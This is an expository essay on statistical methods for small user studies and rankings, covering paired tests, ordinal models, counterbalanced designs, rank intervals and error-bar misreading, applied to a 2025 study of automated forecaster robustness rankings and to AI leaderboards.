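| Change from graphs to ranking | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| People in group B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

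In group A, 14 people found the ranking easier and two found it much harder. Group B is nearly evenly divided, with nine people who found it easier and seven who found it slightly harder. The tests give these two-sided p-values:

| Test | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sign test | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| Wilcoxon, dropping unchanged answers first | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| Wilcoxon, ranking unchanged answers, then dropping them | 0.010 | 0.21 |

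The t-test does not distinguish between the two groups, while the sign test gives strong evidence in one and none in the other. Changing the treatment of unchanged answers, a software setting that many users never check, reverses the order of the two Wilcoxon results. Unchanged answers are common on a five-point scale, so the researcher should decide in advance how to handle them.

A product designer would also have reason to keep the ranking and find out what went wrong for two people if the results looked like Group A, but to offer both displays if they looked like Group B. The published averages fit both groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues could show which one matches their data by publishing the 26 pairs of ratings, or just the number of people who moved in each direction.

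### When the sign and Wilcoxon tests part

The two tests also give different results on real data. *KAIROS* (Feng, Lan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pretrained forecaster called Kairos and compared it with a rival, Sundial, and with three altered versions of Kairos. The benchmark has 97 tasks from only 28 datasets, and many tasks reuse the same data at a different frequency or forecast length. The researchers therefore averaged the results within each dataset and tested 28 differences.

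Grouping the tasks by dataset was a good decision because it avoided exaggerating the evidence. Kairos had a lower error than Sundial on 64 of the 97 tasks, and a sign test that treated the tasks as independent would give a p-value of about 0.002. When the tasks were grouped, Kairos won on 20 of 28 datasets, and the p-value was 0.036. In the user study, treating 26 people in three panels as 78 separate pairs would exaggerate the evidence in the same way.

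| Kairos compared with | Wins–losses | Sign test | After Holm | Wilcoxon | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial | 20–8 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| A version that cuts the series into pieces of fixed length | 19–9 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.018 | 0.036 |

Both tests showed clearly significant differences from the other two versions, but for the fixed-length version they give different results even before the correction. Kairos won only 19 to 9, which could easily be luck, but its wins tended to be larger than its losses, and only the Wilcoxon test accounts for their size. The typical improvement was still small, a 1.06% reduction in error with a 95% interval from 0.10% to 2.51%. A significant Wilcoxon test does not show whether users would notice the difference.

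Feng and colleagues give the same explanation for Sundial, that the improvement is significant once the size of the differences is considered. The uncorrected p-values don't support this, because the sign test's p-value is slightly smaller than the Wilcoxon test's. The two tests disagree only because Holm's correction was applied separately to each kind of test. The Sundial result had the third-smallest p-value among the four sign tests, so the correction doubled it. It had the largest among the four Wilcoxon tests, so the correction left it unchanged. Whether Kairos "significantly" beat Sundial therefore depended on the results of the other comparisons.

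The better test depends on the purpose. The sign test checks whether more people gain than lose, and it makes the fewest assumptions about a rating scale. But it discards information, so it often misses real differences in small groups. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre, which is false in both invented groups. It also relies partly on the equal-steps assumption, because it ranks a move from 1 to 3 above a move from 4 to 5.

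### Ordinal models for five-point answers

Average ratings can mislead when the steps between ratings are unequal. Suppose one person rates the graphs 2 for ease of use, another rates them 5, and both rate the ranking 4. The graphs average 3.5 and the ranking averages 4, so the ranking looks easier. But if people hesitate to give the top mark, a 5 might represent as much ease as a 7 would on an evenly spaced scale. The graphs would then average 4.5 and look easier.

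An ordinal model estimates the spacing instead of assuming it. It supposes that each person has an unobserved, continuous feeling of ease, and that four cut-points divide this feeling into the five answers. One version for the user study is

P(answer ≤ k) = Φ(θₖ − βx − u)

θₖ is the cut-point between answers k and k + 1, and x is 0 for the graphs and 1 for the ranking. β is how much easier people find the ranking than the graphs, u is the person's general tendency to find things easy, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If θ₃ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the chance that a person with an average u answers 4 or 5 is 31% for the graphs and 46% for the ranking.

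Statisticians call this a cumulative link mixed model, where "mixed" refers to the separate u for each person. *Asymmetries in the Acceptability and Felicity of English Negative Dependencies*, a linguistics study, used such models for seven-point ratings. It explains that they can account for participants being especially reluctant to choose the lowest rating, which in effect widens the step between 1 and 2.

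Support for these models is growing. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) reviewed recent human–computer interaction research and found that researchers use both t-tests and rank-based tests for such answers but give little thought to what the tests assume. They recommend cumulative link models instead. The psychologists Liddell and Kruschke made a stronger case, summarised in *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables*, that averaging such answers can distort the size of effects, produce too many false positives and even reverse the difference between two groups.

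Others think the danger is exaggerated. *Development of the SWB-HL*, which tested a well-being questionnaire on 173 older adults with hearing loss, cites research that found ordinary methods appropriate for five-point answers unless the answers are extremely skewed. The questionnaire's developers calculated the average for each of its 18 items both ways, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.92. This suggests that both methods put the items in a similar order, but the gaps between items could still differ in size.

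In the 2025 study, the average ratings were between 2.5 and 3.3 and the standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5, so the answers were spread over the scale and probably not extremely skewed. The t-test's assumption of equal steps is therefore unlikely to be its worst problem. An ordinal model would still help because it can analyse all three panels together. The researcher should then let β vary from person to person, since someone who likes rankings in one panel will probably like them in the next. Otherwise, the model treats that person's three gains as independent evidence.

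Such a model is hard to estimate with only 26 people. *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth*, a survey on attitudes to wildlife, reports that the standard fitting methods may fail to find the best solution and often give p-values that are too low in small and moderate samples. The survey used Bayesian models instead, which combine the data with explicit prior assumptions.

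A sensible compromise is to choose one main analysis in advance and report a second as a check. *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of how people read plain-language summaries of research, did this by fitting a linear and an ordinal model to each rating, such as reading ease. For a small study of rankings, the main analysis can be a paired t-test with its confidence interval, as long as the researcher also reports how many people moved up, down or not at all.

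### Problems that no test can fix

In each panel, one difficulty question was about making a ranking from graphs, and the other was about comparing systems with a finished ranking. Reading a ranking is less work than making one, and this alone could explain an average gain of half a point, even if the ranking were wrong.

The order was also fixed, because participants always used the graphs first. By the time they saw the ranking, they had already studied the same systems and formed a view of them. That familiarity probably made the second task easier whatever the display, although tired participants might have found it harder. Let the display effect be the true advantage of the ranking, and the order effect be the change that comes from doing something second. The study measured

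gain = display effect + order effect

and one equation can't determine two unknowns. More participants would make the interval narrower, but it would be an interval for the sum.

The panels also appeared in a fixed order, with fairness first. Any difference between the fairness and robustness results could therefore reflect practice with the task or growing familiarity with the automated rankings, rather than the property participants were judging.

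Finally, all these ratings measure how easy a task felt. Nobody checked whether participants understood the systems better with the ranking than with the graphs. The ranking may have felt easier because it leaves out information that makes the comparison difficult, such as the size of the gaps between systems, and participants may not have noticed the omission.

### A better design

The first improvement is to vary the order. Half the participants use the graphs first and the other half use the ranking first, a procedure known as counterbalancing. For the second half, the order effect works in favour of the graphs:

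gain = display effect − order effect

The display effect is then the average of the two groups' gains, and the order effect is half the difference between them. Suppose people who start with the graphs rate the ranking 0.54 points easier, as in the drop-to-zero panel, and people who start with the ranking rate it only 0.10 points easier. The display effect would be 0.32 and the order effect 0.22, so the original design would have overstated the ranking's advantage by about two-thirds.

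This calculation assumes that the order effect is the same in both directions, which would be false if everyone judged the same systems twice. Someone who has just read the finished ranking already knows the answer when the graphs appear, while someone who starts with the graphs has only a guess. Using two sets of systems of similar difficulty solves most of this problem:

| Group | First task | Second task |
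|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set 1 with graphs | Set 2 with ranking |
| 2 | Set 1 with ranking | Set 2 with graphs |
| 3 | Set 2 with graphs | Set 1 with ranking |
| 4 | Set 2 with ranking | Set 1 with graphs |

Researchers assign people to the four groups at random. Each set then appears equally often with each display and in each position, so an unusually easy set can't make the ranking seem easier to use than the graphs.

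The alternative is to show each person only one display. Neither display can then influence answers about the other, and participants can't guess that the study is comparing them. But given the spread of answers in the drop-to-zero panel, this design would need about 80 people in two groups to match the precision of 26 people who rate both displays. The larger sample is worthwhile if a pilot study shows that seeing one display changes how people use the other.

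Participants should do the same task and answer the same questions about it whether they see the ranking or the graphs. For example, the researcher names two systems and asks which one's errors will grow less if some prices are wrongly recorded as zero. Participants answer from the display they have, then rate how difficult the question was.

The right answer to such a question must come from a source other than the scores that produced the ranking, such as newly disturbed data or artificial systems whose robustness the researcher has set. If it came from those scores, everyone who can read a list would be "correct", and the ranking would beat the graphs by definition. With a separate source, people who rely on the automated ranking will get a question wrong when the ranking is wrong about that pair, as they would at work.

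Some questions should also favour the graphs, because a fair test has to measure what users lose with a plain ranking as well as what they gain. For example, the researcher could ask whether the difference between the two best systems is large enough to justify paying more for the better one, which a plain ranking doesn't show.

For right and wrong answers to a single question, the paired analysis is again a sign test, here called McNemar's test. Suppose that, of 26 people, 12 answer correctly with both displays, three with neither, nine only with the ranking and two only with the graphs. The 15 who did equally well with both displays don't favour either one, so the test compares nine with two, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.065. Asking several questions per display would give a more precise result, and the researcher could then compare each person's two totals.

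She should also record how long each answer takes. Times are usually skewed, since a participant who answers the phone may take ten minutes, so she should analyse their logarithms. A difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio of times, so she can report a result such as "people needed half as long with the ranking". She should include the time spent reading any explanation of the ranking, because graphs of errors may need less explanation.

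Time and accuracy should be measured together, because people can answer faster by thinking less. If participants are faster with the ranking and at least as accurate, it has made the task easier in a way that matters to an analyst. But participants could also be faster and rate the task as easier while making more mistakes, in which case relying on the ease ratings alone would mean choosing the worse display.

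## What non-experts take from rankings, graphs and intervals

Participants in the 2025 study tended to find the automated ranking easier to use than graphs, but this doesn't show that they drew the right conclusions from it. Every display leaves something out, and experiments on error bars suggest that readers often guess wrongly about what is missing.

### One set of results in four displays

Suppose a researcher tests four forecasters, K, L, M and N, on 100 windows each and records how much drop-to-zero increases their errors. Each forecaster's increase varies across windows with a standard deviation of $5, so its average increase has a standard error of $5/√100 = $0.50. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about $1, on each side of the average.

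| System | Ranking | Bar graph (average growth) | Score with 95% interval | Rank with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | $4.00 | $3.00 to $5.00 | 1 to 3 |
| L | 2 | $4.30 | $3.30 to $5.30 | 1 to 3 |
| M | 3 | $4.90 | $3.90 to $5.90 | 1 to 3 |
| N | 4 | $9.00 | $8.00 to $10.00 | 4 |

The ranking makes the steps from K to N look equal. It doesn't show that K and L differ by 30 cents while M and N differ by more than $4, and averages of $4.00, $8.00, $8.70 and $9.00 would give the same list. It also doesn't show how much of the order is due to chance. Even if the measured averages were exactly right, a new sample of windows would put L ahead of K about one time in three.

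The bar graph shows the gaps between systems but not the noise. Scores with intervals show both, but the reader has to work out which systems differ. Ranks with intervals show her which ones differ, but they hide the size of the gaps, because N would be fourth whether its errors grew by $9 or $90. A rank interval of 1 to 3 is also ambiguous, because the three systems may be practically equal or the researcher may have tested too few windows to separate them.

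### The case for a ranking and the case against

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) attributes the appeal of rankings to the short answers they give to questions such as which places are best or worst. For some decisions a short answer is enough. If an analyst must choose one of the four forecasters and they all cost the same, K is the best choice on this evidence, however wide the intervals are. L may be better, but then choosing K will probably do her little harm, because the two are so close.

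The statistical case against plain league tables is that their ranks are only estimates. In 1996, the statisticians Goldstein and Spiegelhalter proposed resampling the data to estimate the uncertainty in each rank, so that tables could show it.

Uncertainty in a ranking matters most when people have a lot to lose by acting on it. A family that moves house has more to lose from a false difference than an analyst choosing between equally priced forecasters. In Seattle and the surrounding county, the Creating Moves to Opportunity experiment helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods with high upward mobility, where children from poor families tend to earn more as adults. The experimenters chose the top third of neighbourhoods by estimated mobility. Mogstad and colleagues found that a neighbourhood's place in that group could be due to noise alone, so nobody could be statistically confident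 beforehand that the moves would help.

### How pairwise differences give rank intervals

A system's true rank depends only on how many systems are truly better than it. Mogstad and colleagues therefore build rank intervals from differences between pairs of systems:

1. Calculate the difference between the two averages in every pair, and its standard error.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true differences with 95% probability.
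3. For each system, count how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. A pair differs clearly if its interval excludes zero.
4. With p systems, the rank interval runs from 1 + (number clearly better) to p − (number clearly worse).

In the example, the standard error of a difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = $0.71. If the four systems were equally robust, multiplying this by the usual 1.96 would give about a 20% chance of at least one false difference among the six pairs. A multiplier of 2.57 reduces this chance to 5% and gives a margin of $1.82.

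| Pair | Difference | Separate windows (margin $1.82) | Same windows (margin $0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and L | $0.30 | Unclear | Unclear |
| L and M | $0.60 | Unclear | Unclear |
| K and M | $0.90 | Unclear | K is better |
| N and any other | $4.10 or more | N is worse | N is worse |

With separate windows, no system is clearly better than K and only N is clearly worse, so K's rank interval runs from 1 to 3. L and M have the same interval, so the data are not enough to rank the three against each other. All three are clearly better than N, so N's interval contains only rank 4.

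The last column of the table is for a test that gives every system the same windows, as robustness tests normally do. A difficult window then tends to raise every system's errors. If the averages of any two systems have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference falls to 0.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = $0.32, and the margin falls to $0.81. K is now clearly better than M, and the rank intervals become 1 to 2 for K, 1 to 3 for L and 2 to 3 for M.

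The graph of scores with intervals would look the same in both cases. The intervals of K and M would overlap, and even an expert couldn't tell from the graph that the two systems differ. A list with tied groups can't show the result either, because L could share a place with either K or M, but K and M can't share one.

A researcher who cares about only one system needs three comparisons, which lowers the multiplier to about 2.35. She can also ask which systems could be among the best few. Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five American commuting zones ranked by upward mobility. Linton was clearly first, but any of the next three could have been second, so four zones could belong in the top two. Jordan ranked fourth, but its rank interval ran from 2 to 5 because its estimate was much less precise than the others.

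In *csranks*, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) provide free software for these calculations and apply it to the 2018 mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Among 37 countries, the United Kingdom ranked 13th, with an interval from 7 to 23. Twelve countries could have belonged in the top five. Ranks at the ends of the table were more certain, and Colombia's interval contained only last place.

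The resampling method that Goldstein and Spiegelhalter proposed is simpler and good enough for checking whether an automated ranking is stable. But the researcher shouldn't call the resulting range of ranks a 95% interval. Mogstad and colleagues show that with more than two systems, this range can contain the true rank less than 95% of the time, and earlier work found that the method performs poorly when systems are close.

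The pairwise method works for any objects, including forecasting rules, as long as the intervals for the differences are valid. With APE, the researcher would first have to account for the upward bias from taking the largest of several estimates.

### Why overlapping bars mislead

For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues invited researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a graph on a website. The task was to move two averages with error bars until the difference between them was just statistically significant at the 5% level. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance and didn't adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars.

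The correct positions follow from the standard error of a difference. For two independent averages with the same standard error s, the difference is just significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77s. Their 95% intervals then still overlap by more than a quarter of their length, while bars of one standard error to each side have a gap between them. A reader who looks for the point where the bars touch would be wrong in both cases:

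| Bars that just touch | Distance between the averages | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error to each side | 2s | 0.16 |
| 95% confidence intervals | 3.92s | 0.006 |

Judging whether two results differ by whether their bars overlap is therefore too strict with 95% intervals and too lenient with standard errors. The second problem is particularly relevant to AI because, according to the newsletter article *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI companies very often draw bars of one standard error in their benchmark charts. In its example, GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar doesn't overlap the others. The article also claims that people treat such a bar as nearly certain to contain the true value, although the probability is only about 68%. The responses Belia and colleagues collected support the article's general warning,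 but they don't establish that people are this confident.

The respondents also did not realize that it matters whether two averages are independent or come from repeated measurements of the same subjects. In the forecasting example, whether K was clearly better than M depended on whether the windows were separate or shared. Non-experts are unlikely to do better at this than published researchers, so whoever makes the display should do the pairwise comparisons for them.

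### The average and the next result

Even a reader who interprets a confidence interval correctly may use it to answer the wrong question. The interval shows how precisely the researcher knows a system's average, but an analyst may want to know how the system will do on her next forecast. Single results vary much more than the estimated average. If growth in error is roughly normally distributed, it falls between about −$6 and $14 in 95% of K's windows, and between about −$1 and $19 in 95% of N's. Testing more windows would shrink the confidence intervals but leave these ranges unchanged.

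Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested how the choice between the two kinds of interval affects people without special training. They recruited 2,400 people online for each of two experiments. Participants imagined a contest in which the player who slides a boulder furthest wins 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the ordinary one. The standard deviation was about 15 metres for both. Renting the special boulder raised the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, so the rental was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars.

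In the first experiment, one group saw 95% confidence intervals for the average distance, and another saw intervals that contained 95% of individual slides. The researchers analysed the answers of the 1,743 people who passed an attention check.

| What participants saw | Average offer for the boulder | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for the average | 80 | 86% |
| Intervals for single slides | 50 | 67% |
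| Correct value | 17.5 | 57% |

Both groups were too optimistic, but the group that saw intervals for the average was much further off. Some participants got a caption that described both kinds of interval. This narrowed the difference in offers to 72 against 54 but didn't remove it, so a careful caption is not a substitute for a suitable graph.

The second experiment added a display of the same confidence intervals on the wider scale needed for single slides, and an animation that showed one random slide per boulder in each frame. For the same small advantage, average offers were 88 with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the wider scale, 52 with intervals for single slides and 49 with the animation.

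Hofman and colleagues also tested a much better boulder, which gave a true chance of winning of 76%, compared with 57% for the weaker one. People who saw confidence intervals raised their estimates by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for people who saw single slides, shown as intervals or as an animation. This was partly because many people in the confidence-interval group had already estimated nearly 100% for the weaker boulder.

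Intervals for single outcomes suited this task because participants had to predict one contest, so these results don't show that such intervals are the best display in general. Confidence intervals would have been more informative if the question had been which boulder slides further on average. In the forecasting example, K is clearly more robust than N on average, but if their results vary independently, K would do better in only about 76% of comparisons between single windows. Someone who saw only the two widely separated confidence intervals would probably expect a figure close to 100%.

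Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the confusion. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found it even among experts in three experiments with analyses fixed in advance, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*. Hofman and Goldstein co-wrote that paper, so a test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

Marking the average on a graph can also slightly bias people's estimates of an effect and their decisions. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) found this in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, which compared four ways of showing uncertainty, each with and without the mark. The researchers warn that readers may ignore the uncertainty and take the visual distance between two averages as the size of the effect. A chart of K, L and M alone, with a scale from $4 to $5, would make this mistake more likely because a difference of 90 cents would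 span most of the scale.

### Whether stated uncertainty reduces trust

A company might leave out intervals for fear that users will stop trusting its ranking. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

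Across the online experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1% considered it slightly less certain than readers who saw no range, but didn't trust it significantly less. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that unquantified statements reduced trust in the information more than ranges did. A leaderboard that prints "1st to 3rd" next to a system should therefore lose less trust than one with a general warning that its rankings are uncertain.

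A range can keep people's trust without telling them much about how uncertain a figure is. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' online experiments, a fourfold difference in the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. People noticed that there was a range but apparently not how wide it was. They had no context for judging whether 100,000 unemployed people is a large margin. A rank interval may be easier to judge, because "1st to 3rd out of four" shows how much of the ranking it covers, but the experiments didn't test ranks.

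### Uncertainty on AI leaderboards

AI leaderboards that show uncertainty often attach an interval to each model's score and leave the reader to compare the intervals. A site can turn the intervals into ranks by giving each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. In the forecasting example, where lower scores are better, the equivalent rule would put K, L and M joint first. The rule is easy to explain, but it shows only the best rank each system could have. It also relies on whether intervals overlap, so it would miss the clear difference between K and M when they share windows.

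Intervals for individual scores also don't show whether the model in first place is the best. The winner is chosen after the results are in, so when many models are nearly equal, luck partly determines which one comes first. *The Leaderboard Lottery* measured this problem on data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared language models on several benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the questions, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. They propose instead publishing a set of plausible winners that contains the best model with at least 95% probability. On many benchmarks, this set contained between 8 and 35 models.

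These numbers matter more for advertising than for choosing a model. If 20 models are nearly equal, a user who picks the second best loses almost nothing. But a company whose model ranks first has little basis for calling it the best.

Leaderboards based on users' votes have a related weakness, because a few votes can decide which model ranks first. In February 2026, MIT News described a study in which removing 83 of 2,575 evaluations changed the top model on one platform. The Decoder reported that removing fewer than 0.3% of the ratings was enough on most platforms. The researchers looked for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. Many of the influential votes looked like user errors, in which people chose the clearly worse answer. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for random variation between votes but doesn't show that first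 place depends on a few probable mistakes.

The width of a rank interval also depends on which kinds of variation the researcher includes. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that language models' rankings on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, varied substantially from one subject to another. If a researcher computes rank intervals for forecasters only by resampling windows of six companies' share prices, the intervals don't show how the ranking would change for a seventh company.

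Rankings can also hide disagreement between users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes two imaginary groups of users who produce the same pairwise results for six models, and therefore the same Bradley–Terry ranking. In the first group, 60% of users prefer the models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% have the opposite order. In the second group, preferences are more mixed, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The top three models, a, b and c, therefore work well for everyone in the second group, but they are the three least favourite models of 40% of the first group. No interval would reveal this problem, and more votes would only make the misleading ranking more precise. The remedy is to show separate rankings for users with different needs.

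### Choosing a display and testing comprehension

The best display depends on the decision it informs. Each question in the table uses the four forecasters tested on separate windows to check whether a participant understands what the display shows or hides.

| Decision | Display | Comprehension question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of several systems that cost the same | Ranking | How much more robust is K than L? | The ranking doesn't show this |
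| Decide whether a better system is worth a higher price | Bar graph | How much more does N's error grow than M's? | $4.10 |
| Check systems against a fixed limit | Scores with intervals | For which systems is average growth clearly below $5.50? | K and L |
| Decide which systems to rule out as the best | Ranks with intervals | Which systems could be the most robust? | K, L and M |
| Prepare for a single forecast | Intervals for single results | In about how many of 100 comparisons between single windows would K's error grow less than N's? | 76 |

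An answer between about 66 and 86 is good enough for the last question, because few people can read an exact probability from two overlapping intervals. A bar graph is enough for the decision about price only when the gap is large. To choose between K and M, the analyst also needs an interval for the difference between them, because the 90-cent difference could be noise.

When one display has to serve several purposes, a ranked list can show each item's score and rank interval in the same row, such as "K, $4.00, 1st to 3rd". This takes little more effort to read than a plain ranking, and it also shows the gaps between scores and the uncertainty in the ranks.

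Comprehension questions should test whether people can use a display rather than define its terms. *Hypothesis Testing and Confidence Interval Misinterpretations among Psychology Researchers and Students*, a self-published review by The Research, combined four studies with 1,683 participants and found that 97% misinterpreted confidence intervals in at least one way. But someone who can't explain what the 95% in a 95% confidence interval refers to may still correctly name the systems that could be best.

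Every question should offer "this display doesn't show it" as an answer. That answer should be correct for only some of the questions, so that cautious participants can't score well by always choosing it. The researcher should also give some participants a version with much narrower intervals, in which only K could be the most robust. If these participants still name K, L and M, they have noticed that the display contains intervals but not how wide the intervals are.

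## How many people and how many systems a study needs

Lakkaraju and colleagues call their user study preliminary and suggest repeating it at a larger scale. The study sampled systems, perturbations and share prices as well as people, so a repeat could enlarge any of these samples.

| Sample | Size in the 2025 study | What a larger sample would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | Whether other users would judge the same systems in the same way |
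| Systems | 6, plus an ideal one | Whether people and the score would agree about a new forecaster |
| Perturbations | 2 | Whether they would agree under another kind of fault |
| Example series | Share prices of at most six companies | Whether they would agree on other data |

A thousand participants would show almost exactly how users rank these six systems, but not how they would rank another six. If the automated score agrees with users on these systems by chance, adding participants only makes the estimate of that agreement more precise.

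Research on automatic scores for text summaries shows how much the choice of systems matters. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) split the summarizing systems and the documents into halves. They calculated a 95% interval for the correlation between an automatic score and human ratings on one half, then checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. Depending on the dataset, it did in 58% to 70% of trials when the interval allowed only for the choice of documents, 76% to 81% when it allowed only for the choice of systems, and 82% to 98% when it allowed for both.

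The researchers took 95% as the ideal, which is too strict because the second result is noisy too. Even a perfect interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Intervals based on documents alone contain it much less often than that. With 16 systems, the interval for ROUGE-2, a score that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, ran from −0.09 to 0.84 on Kendall's τ. The score could therefore have put from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems in the wrong order.

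More example series help on the automated side, where scoring them takes little effort. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that confidence intervals became narrower when the automatic score used every available document instead of only those that people had judged. This supports calculating a forecaster's raw score on all windows, even if participants see only a few of them.

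### Approximate intervals for the three correlations

The usual interval for a correlation relies on Fisher's transformation. A correlation can't exceed 1, so estimates near 1 have much more room to err downwards than upwards. The transformation stretches the scale so that the errors become roughly symmetrical. For the drop-to-zero correlation of 0.91, with seven systems, it works like this:

1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) = ½ ln(1.91/0.09) = 1.53.
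2. Calculate the standard error: √(1.06/(n − 3)) = √(1.06/4) = 0.51.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 0.52 to 2.54.
4. Transform both ends back with ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1). The interval runs from 0.48 to 0.99.

The 1.06 comes from an older formula meant for correlations below 0.8. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) replaced it with 1 + ρ²/2, which widens the interval for high correlations.

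| Panel | ρ | 95% interval, older formula | 95% interval, newer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, drop-to-zero | 0.91 | 0.48 to 0.99 | 0.35 to 0.99 |
| Fairness | 0.73 | −0.08 to 0.96 | −0.17 to 0.97 |
| Robustness, value-halved | 0.14 | −0.70 to 0.82 | −0.69 to 0.81 |

Under drop-to-zero, people and the method probably agree, but the agreement could be anywhere from modest to nearly perfect. The fairness result is compatible with no agreement, and the value-halved result is compatible with almost any level of agreement.

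These intervals are rough. Bonett and Wright tested the formulas only on samples of 20 or more, far more than the seven systems here. The calculation also assumes that each correlation compares a single consensus ranking with the automated one, and that the systems are a random sample of the systems users might meet. The count of seven includes the ideal system. If the 0.91 describes only the other six, the lower end of its interval under the newer formula falls to 0.18.

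The gap between the two perturbations is also uncertain. On the transformed scale, 0.91 and 0.14 differ by 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.73, so the two-sided p-value is roughly 0.06. This calculation treats the panels as independent, although the same people judged both. A better one would need the raw rankings. Some of the gap that Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute to perception could therefore be due to chance.

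### How many systems would be enough

Bonett and Wright also calculated how many observations are needed for a confidence interval of a given width. In a comparison of rankings, each system is one observation.

| Expected ρ | Systems for a 95% interval 0.3 wide | Systems for a 95% interval 0.2 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 72 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 246 |

Few researchers could find 60 distinct forecasters, so a less ambitious target is more realistic. With 20 systems and an observed ρ of 0.8, the interval stays just above 0.5, which is enough to show that agreement is at least moderate. If the goal is only to detect a correlation of size r, 8/r² observations give at least an 80% chance of success, according to MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required*, a reference page from a Cambridge research unit. The rule is for Pearson correlations, but it should be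 close enough for planning. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take 32 systems, and detecting one of 0.14 would take about 400.

*TS-Fault* compared 21 forecasters, so a study could include 20, but nobody can carefully rank 20 systems at once. Each person can instead rank six drawn at random. With 60 participants, about 18 people would judge each system. The researcher should avoid filling the list with variants of one model. Gemini with and without plots, for example, probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so together they provide less information than two unrelated systems.

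### The power of the paired test

The number of people matters more for the question of ease, because each participant provides one difference in ease between the ranking and the graphs. Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the true effect has a given size. For a paired t-test, power depends on the number of people and on the standardized difference d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

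Dividing a published t-value by √26 gives d, so the drop-to-zero result has d = 1.89/5.10 = 0.37. If that were the true value, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 26 people would detect it only about 45% of the time. The number of people needed for 80% power is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² + 2

where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that lets 80% of studies pass it. The small correction of 2 allows for estimating the standard deviation. The formula gives about 60 people for d = 0.37. For the other two panels, with d = 0.32 and d = 0.23, it gives about 80 and 150.

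Studies in related fields have long had low statistical power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 117 comparisons from 41 papers in which people rated the output of language systems. In the most common design, three people rated each of 100 items. Under typical assumptions about how much ratings vary, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale, so it would usually have missed a half-point gain in ease.

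### The smallest difference that matters

The figures of 60, 80 and 150 people show how weak the 2025 study was, but they are a poor basis for planning the next one. About 15 people would be enough if the true drop-to-zero gain were 1.13 points, the top of its 95% interval, but no number would be enough if the gain were zero, which the interval also includes. Calculating a finished study's power from its own result is also unhelpful, because it mostly restates the p-value. For example, a study whose result is exactly at the significance threshold always appears to have had about 50% power. Card and colleagues advise against this calculation.

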